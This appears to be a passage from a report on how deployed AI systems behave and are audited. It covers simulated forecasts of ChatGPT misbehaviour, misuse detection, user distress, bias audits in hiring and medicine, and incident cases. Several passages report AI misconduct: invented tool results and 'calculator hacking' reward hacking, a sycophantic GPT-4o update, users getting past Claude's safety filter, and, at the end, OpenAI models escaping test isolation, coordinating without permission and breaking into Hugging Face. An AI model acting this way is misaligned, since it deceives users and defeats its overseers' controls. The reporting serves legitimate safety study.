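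The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The simplest prediction is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards, which cover only banned content such as hate speech. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed the prompts, so they gave no prediction. When smaller changes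 are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation was clearly better, but a few cases account for most of its lead.

The simulated conversations were also hard for models to distinguish from real ones. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

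Predicting the actual rates is harder. Across 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect match. But some types of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets their order roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

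The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate speech | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
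| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row would have been very useful before release, because the simulation predicted that this kind of dishonesty would triple, and it did. The worst failure is in the last row, which covers calculator hacking, GPT-5.1's habit of presenting sums as web searches. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what earns a reward in training instead of what its developers wanted. GPT-5.4 did it 21 times as often as forecast, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

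Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to the simulation. They ran the models through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and behaviour that involves a browser can easily depend on how the browser works. They have since fixed the mismatch and estimate that without such problems their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could remove most of the error.

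They had also predicted that the simulation would do better than assuming no change, but overall it didn't. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories but was slightly worse on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in eight of those. This is to be expected, since assuming no change works well when little changes. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

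The overall result depends heavily on one category, stating untruths. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for it as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Before the team corrected this, the simulation was ahead on average, though not by a statistically significant margin. The corrected figures would also favour the simulation if that category were excluded. Twenty categories and one release seem too few to tell which method is better overall.

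The team made its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. In April 2026, several weeks after the release, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, so the comparison was fair, but OpenAI could not have used the new forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

### Simulations for agents and outsiders

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but an agent may edit files or send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model take such actions on live systems could cause the damage the test was supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and gave the second model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

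They then asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. This is promising, but it required a full copy of the code each agent was working on, which a developer will rarely have for a customer's business.

Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. An independent researcher without the developer's records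 could therefore still get a rough idea of which faults are common in a chatbot. Nobody has shown that this works for agents or for other companies' models.

### Looking for misuse

Misuse is harder to count than a model's own faults because the people responsible try to look like ordinary customers. When OpenAI detects that someone may be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers who can ban the account, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

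Investigators who search a developer's records mostly find the problems they are looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place, even though it had records of them.

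Some abuse becomes visible only when a developer compares many accounts. A request for a cheerful restaurant review looks harmless, but 500 accounts asking for almost the same review probably belong to one operation. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used its tool Clio to find this general kind of coordinated abuse and to watch for unexpected problems when it launched new features. *What LLM Users Want*, an article on the Clio study, reports that Clio also showed two kinds of error in Anthropic's safety filter. Many users had found ways round it to have Claude take part in sexually explicit role-play, and it had flagged some groups of harmless conversations. A developer that counted only flagged conversations would have missed the role-play that got past the filter and counted harmless conversations as misuse.

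Detecting misuse also depends partly on luck. In one conversation in Sheahan's study, a user asked ChatGPT to help rewrite a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance fraud. ChatGPT had earlier warned against asking for money, but it wrote the message. The AI judge flagged the conversation only because it mistook the distress in the message for the user's own, so it would have missed a calmer message.

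The study by Williams and colleagues gives some idea of how often ChatGPT complies with criminal requests. GPT-5.4 helped with violent crime in about 16 of every 100,000 answers and with non-violent crime in about 11. These figures don't show how many people asked for such help or whether the answers helped them. They also exclude the API and Codex, which are more useful than a chat window for automating an attack.

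Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned and what the people behind them were doing. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, and they help other companies recognise it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. The number of banned accounts rises when there is more misuse, but also when a company hires more investigators or when one gang opens 50 accounts. The reports also leave out skilled attackers who were never caught. A company that reports many bans may therefore have a safer product than one that reports none.

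### Distress, attachment and loss of control

Developers have also published figures on users who may be in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, severe mental illness or unusual attachment to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

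| What the developer counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, per week | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, per week | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, per week | 0.07% |
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
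| Claude conversations with signs that a user had acted on, or adopted, a distorted view of reality | 0.048% |
| Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |

The newsletter Platformer put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week when OpenAI published its estimates. At a rate of 0.15%, about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT didn't necessarily make any of them suicidal, since many people have such thoughts without a chatbot and some will have turned to it for help. But a fault affecting 1% of these users would still affect 12,000 people a week.

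Small errors in detection can greatly distort such low rates. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide. A detector that catches eight of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag 18 people, ten of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Clinicians who judged the chatbot's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so better software can't remove all the uncertainty.

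It also matters what each figure counts. OpenAI found signs that users were emotionally attached to ChatGPT in 0.03% of messages. The same share of GPT-5.4's answers broke OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance, but that figure counts answers that encouraged attachment.

Traffic records can also show whether a fix worked in real use. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. The update helped, but in mental health conversations it helped less than OpenAI's test suggested. On the test, which used difficult conversations, the share of unsatisfactory answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while OpenAI estimated the reduction in real use at 65%. For suicide and self-harm the two figures were much closer, at 61% on the test and 65% in real use.

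In the severe cases in the Claude study, Claude repeatedly agreed with users that they were victims of a conspiracy, or told them that they really were prophets. Some users asked Claude to write every word of their romantic messages, over 50 or more exchanges, and apparently sent what it wrote. A few later regretted it and said the messages had not sounded like them. Claude invented false information less often than it agreed too readily with what users already believed.

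These problems were concentrated in a small part of Claude's use. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A single average across all conversations would hide this difference. It would also fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if conversations about relationships didn't improve.

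Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards. The 0.048% in the table, about 720 conversations, counts only actual harm that users noticed or mentioned, so it is probably too low. But an AI model made the ratings, and wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce a figure of that size, so the true rate could also be lower.

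Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with potential for disempowerment more often than to others, so a company that trains its models to earn approval could make the problem worse without noticing. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude, the people who leave feedback, or how much they trust AI may have changed.

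### What agents are able to do

A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent can delete a file or send money itself. What an agent can do depends on its tools, so Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted the tools that developers have published for agents. This method requires no access to company records.

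Stein searched public collections of software that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. The search found 177,436 tools, up from about 4,900 in January 2025. A language model sorted them by whether they read information, analyse it or change something, such as by sending an email or moving a file. Fourteen people checked samples and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

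Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development accounted for most of the tools and 90% of downloads. But the number of published packages that could make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year. Many of these payments were in cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover after a mistake.

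Downloads are a weak measure of use. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and the calculation counts each download as one use of every tool in the package. Someone may also install a tool and try it only once. The data include none of companies' private tools. Stein acknowledges that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

The study still supports the modest conclusion that agents have gained much more power to act and that many developers want them to have it. Regulators could use such counts as an early warning, and Stein developed the payments analysis in a trial with Britain's financial authorities. The method will become less useful as general tools spread, because a download of a payment tool suggests what the agent will do, but an agent could use a browser to book a train or to empty a bank account.

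### Whose conversations are missing

The published statistics mostly describe people chatting with a consumer app. Williams and colleagues left out businesses on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, apart from the separate experiment with OpenAI's own staff. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer use of Claude and removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent.

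These exclusions protect privacy or keep the analysis manageable, but they remove some of the riskiest uses. A recruiter who attaches 40 CVs and asks for a shortlist would not appear in the ChatGPT study, even when using a personal account. Neither would a bank's customer service system built on the API. People may also choose a temporary chat because the subject is embarrassing or painful, in which case the sample would contain too few of those conversations.

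The ChatGPT study doesn't measure bias even in the conversations that remain, because none of its 20 categories covers whether the model treats groups differently. The categories include hate speech, but a model can be polite to everyone and still give some groups worse advice. To measure this, a developer would need to know or guess which groups its users belong to, and many users would object to that.

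Privacy restrictions make slow effects hard to see. Sharma and colleagues could study only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether someone had become more dependent on Claude over six months. OpenAI has been working on safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. To notice these patterns, a developer has to keep more information about each user, which creates a privacy risk.

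The use of open-weight models leaves no central record. Stein's count of tools includes tools for agents built on such models, but it can't show what those agents did.

Finally, the company that collects the records also chooses the definitions, runs the graders and decides what to publish. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic's staff co-wrote the study of disempowerment, and OpenAI's researchers reported a failed prediction and the error that had hidden it. But most journalists and customers would have seen OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), rather than the paper. The announcement said that in categories where rates had changed substantially, the method beat the assumption that they would stay the same. It left out that the method had shown no advantage overall.

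## Outside audits of bias in systems already in use

Developers have published little from their own records about bias, so much of the evidence about bias in released systems comes from outsiders. Outsiders can find bias without seeing a model's weights or training data, but what they can prove depends on which inputs, results and records they can get.

### How outsiders measure bias

One way to audit a system is to send it several versions of the same request that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated group. If the system consistently treats the versions differently, the changed detail must be the reason. Researchers tested human recruiters this way long before they tested AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The method can miss some bias because real applicants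 differ in more than their names. For example, a hiring tool that marks down career breaks would give equal scores to two CVs that differ only in the name, but it would still reject more mothers.

Auditors can also compare error rates across groups. For a diagnostic tool, these are the share of ill patients it misses and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* uses the usual term, "equalized odds", for rates that are the same for every group. To calculate these rates, auditors need to know the right answers. Doctors often learn later whether a patient was ill, but employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done the job.

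The third option is to compare outcomes, such as who got an interview. This requires records of real use, and a difference in outcomes alone doesn't show what caused it.

### The selection-rate ratio

In hiring, the standard measure of outcomes is the selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio. It is the share of one group that a tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews everyone above a certain score. If a larger share of the men get interviews, the impact ratio for women is the share of women interviewed divided by the share of men interviewed.

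| Score needed for an interview | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 72% | 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90 |
| 80 | 30% | 18% | 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60 |

Under the "four-fifths rule", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American law on workplace discrimination, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also require the difference to be statistically significant, with a test statistic of at least 1.96. The tool would pass in the first row but fail in the second, where the statistic is 1.99. Both rows use the same model and applicants and differ only in the employer's threshold.

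The result also depends on who applies. The tool that marks down career breaks might treat male and female school leavers equally but not men and women in their forties. How the employer uses the score matters too, because using it to decide whom to phone first does less harm than using it to reject people.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair. If 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, a perfect test will flag them at a ratio of 0.5. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and its legal backing in the United States is under pressure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, accuses the Trump administration of attacking the protection against practices that disadvantage one group without good reason.

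A bias score for a model alone therefore can't show whether a product built on it is biased. Reuel and colleagues accept that bias depends on context but still think developers should report such scores, because evidence of stereotypes in a model is a useful warning to whoever builds on it.

### Two audits of hospital algorithms

The best-known audit of this kind examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black patients rated very high-risk had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients in the same group.

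The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing with matched inputs would probably have missed the problem, because changing only the race in a patient's file would have left the costs the same.

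The other audit tested whether a model worked at all in a new place. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined a warning system sold by Epic, a large medical records company, using records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

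Epic had reported that its sepsis model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. At Michigan the figure was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The main results didn't compare groups of patients, so this was not a bias audit. But if a model can perform this much worse at a new hospital, a developer's figures on fairness may not hold there either.

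### Language models tested without a product

Matched inputs work well for testing language models because a researcher can send them hundreds of thousands of CVs. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar candidates. The team estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

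Whether a gap like that breaks the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. A three-point gap gives a ratio of 0.9, which passes, if the employer selects 30% of the favoured group, but 0.7, which fails, if it selects 10%.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, and 31 of these versions described the patient as belonging to a particular group. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

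Both teams tested bare models with instructions they wrote themselves. A real recruiting product might remove names before the model reads a CV, and a hospital might use the model only to summarise notes. The results show tendencies that a deployer should check for, but not how any employer or hospital treats people. The models were also old by late 2026.

### Hiring tools in actual use

The strongest recent evidence from deployed products concerns other kinds of software. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the hiring company pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million job applications. Its tools screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm compared their play with that of the employer's current staff to decide whether to recommend them.

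Pymetrics' own researchers had pooled all applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under American law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, then examined each position separately. The last column of the table gives the share of positions where the tool's results met the standard for adverse impact on each group, after a correction for differences that would arise by chance.

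| Applicants | Recommended, all positions | Ratio to white applicants | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The pooled ratios all pass comfortably, but about a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for positions where the tool disadvantaged them. American guidelines call for discrimination to be assessed job by job, so the pooled ratios are the wrong measure. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

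About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the true figures could be higher or lower. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported an estimate that about 40,000 more applications from "qualified" Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the tool had recommended all groups equally. The study did not measure whether the games predicted success at work, so calling these candidates "qualified" goes too far.

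Because the team had data from many employers, it could also look for people whom the tools rejected everywhere they applied, which an audit of a single employer could not do. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would produce.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a system in which people and software share the work. Staff at Barcelona's public employment agency search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and draw up shortlists for employers. The data included about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

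Overall, men and women did equally well. For jobs with mid-range salaries, though, women's selection-rate ratio was 0.786, just below the four-fifths threshold. Non-binary candidates' ratio was 0.295, but this was based on only 285 records. The most striking result was that nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. No selection-rate ratio could have revealed this absence.

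Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from the staff, which the agency would need to know to fix it. TalentClue did not disclose how it ranked candidates, even to the agency, and nobody recorded which profiles a search had left out. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, which may legitimately explain some of the differences.

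### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to make bias audits compulsory through Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023 and applies to employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditor must be independent and that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

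The law requires selection-rate ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though other discrimination laws would apply.

Few employers have published an audit. The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for them for *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

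The other 98% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. Wright and colleagues named *Null Compliance* (2024), the paper on their earlier search, after this problem. Galdón-Clavell cites their work as showing that 5% of covered employers had posted audits, but nobody knows how many employers are covered.

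The published audits are also hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. If there are too few real applicants, auditors may use test data, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores.

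In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 50 applicants gave no race. If all 50 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 33% (50 of 150) if the tool rejected them all and 67% (100 of 150) if it selected them all. If the most selected group's rate were 55%, the published ratio of the two rates would be 0.91, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21.

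Under this extreme assumption, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

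According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these bias audits. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations proactively or to find out why it received so few complaints. Because three-quarters of test calls were misrouted, the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many people had reason to complain.

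Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more staff, a larger budget and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York's experience is good evidence that requiring companies to publish audit results achieves little without a register, reliable data and an active regulator. It is much weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general, because the city has barely tried to enforce its own requirement.

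### When developers test for bias themselves

Some developers measure bias in their own products, and they can use real conversations to do it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took people's requests to ChatGPT and changed only the user's name. A language model then compared the answers to look for harmful stereotypes. The average rate of such stereotypes was about one in 1,000, with higher rates for older models and for open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

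The study ran a matched-input test on realistic requests at a scale outsiders can rarely match. The low rate is reassuring about how ChatGPT treats its users. But the study did not examine how it treats people whom users ask about, such as applicants who could miss out on a job if ChatGPT gives a recruiter a biased answer about their CVs.

OpenAI's 2026 study of ChatGPT traffic did not repeat the comparison, and Anthropic's bias test for Fable 5.1 used set questions instead of real users' requests.

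### What stands in an auditor's way

Matched-input tests of a live product often require invented people, and a company's terms of service may forbid fake accounts or automated queries. Researchers who go ahead risk losing access or being sued, so many want legal protection. They can instead ask for permission, but developers who share private information can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what gets published, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Pymetrics gave up any right to edit or veto Bommasani and colleagues' research, but few vendors with something to hide would sign such an agreement. Lawsuits, such as the one against the hiring-software company Workday, can force disclosure, but only after someone has suspected harm.

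Even with full access, an auditor may not know who belongs to which group. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. Employers could ask more applicants for their race, sex or disability, but some will reasonably fear that the answer will count against them. Guessing race from a name avoids having to ask but misclassifies some people, and names don't indicate disability.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 in five years. Gerchick and colleagues could not interpret changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits in New York, because the reports often didn't show whether the tool itself had changed. If developers replace models as quickly as Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1, a hiring tool that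 always uses the newest model could change models several times between annual audits.

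## Failures in use and outside the laboratory: six cases

An audit can show that a system treats groups differently, but it rarely shows how a particular failure came about. Explaining a failure requires reconstructing what the developer checked, what happened, who noticed and how long a correction took. The public record of these details is much fuller for some of the six cases here than for others.

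Court complaints contain allegations, which the other side usually disputes. A company's admission of a mistake is stronger evidence because it goes against the company's interest, though the company still chooses what to disclose. A finding of fact comes from a court or regulator that has weighed the evidence.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. A week later, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

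The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Results from automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. A small group of users then tried the update and seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk and were researching emotional reliance.

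Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with a small group of users also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that users liked.

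The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change came about three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also admitted that it had communicated poorly. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, so outsiders had little reason to look for a change. It did not publish how many answers were sycophantic or whether anyone was harmed.

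A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, and human testers partly noticed it without one, so this is weaker evidence against testing before release than it may appear. But the company learned how serious the problem was only when all its users had the update.

### Lawsuits over self-harm

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed. The judge also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. The ruling didn't establish that the claims are true.

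In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court, they accuse the company of selling a defectively designed product, failing to warn of its dangers and causing a wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach". According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

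OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company said in its November 2025 response that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The two sides' figures can both be true. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, while self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. ChatGPT could have done that and still recommended help 100 times. Neither figure settles whether he would have lived without it, which is the hardest question in the case.

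OpenAI was testing its models' answers about suicide when Adam died in the spring of 2025, but tests of single answers can't reproduce the months of conversations described in the complaint. Monitoring also seems to have been incomplete. The family alleges that automated flags existed, but the Khaleej Times reported that OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching for signs of distress.

Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company updated GPT-5 for conversations with people in distress. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, or the company may already have been working on it.

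More suits followed, including two over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he killed before killing himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case about his suicide while a state court dealt with the one about her killing, as Daily Journal (2026) reported. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. The decision concerned which courts should hear the claims and, like the ruling on Character.AI, did not find that a chatbot had contributed to a death.

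### Grok's images and Workday's hiring software

In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, and regulators responded. Developers can test for this failure before release more easily than for phishing or slow harm, because they can ask an image generator to undress someone in a photograph and see at once whether it complies.

Such images are harder to find through users' reactions, because someone who asks for a sexualised picture of a colleague and gets it has no reason to complain. The colleague does, but may never have used the chatbot and may not know the picture exists.

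*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over automated hiring, raises a different problem of evidence. Rejected applicants know about their own applications but not how the software scored everyone else. They would need records like those pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records. Until a court has examined them, a claim that the software discriminates remains an allegation, however plausible.

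### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got round the controls, communicated with one another without permission and looked for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the activity came from a research model built for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

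The test was a safety check to find out what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. OpenAI left out many of the protections that its customers' systems have so that it could measure the models' full ability. It later found that using ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

The tasks also gave the models little reason to stop. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents recognised that they were going beyond what they were allowed to do and refused to continue, but others carried on.

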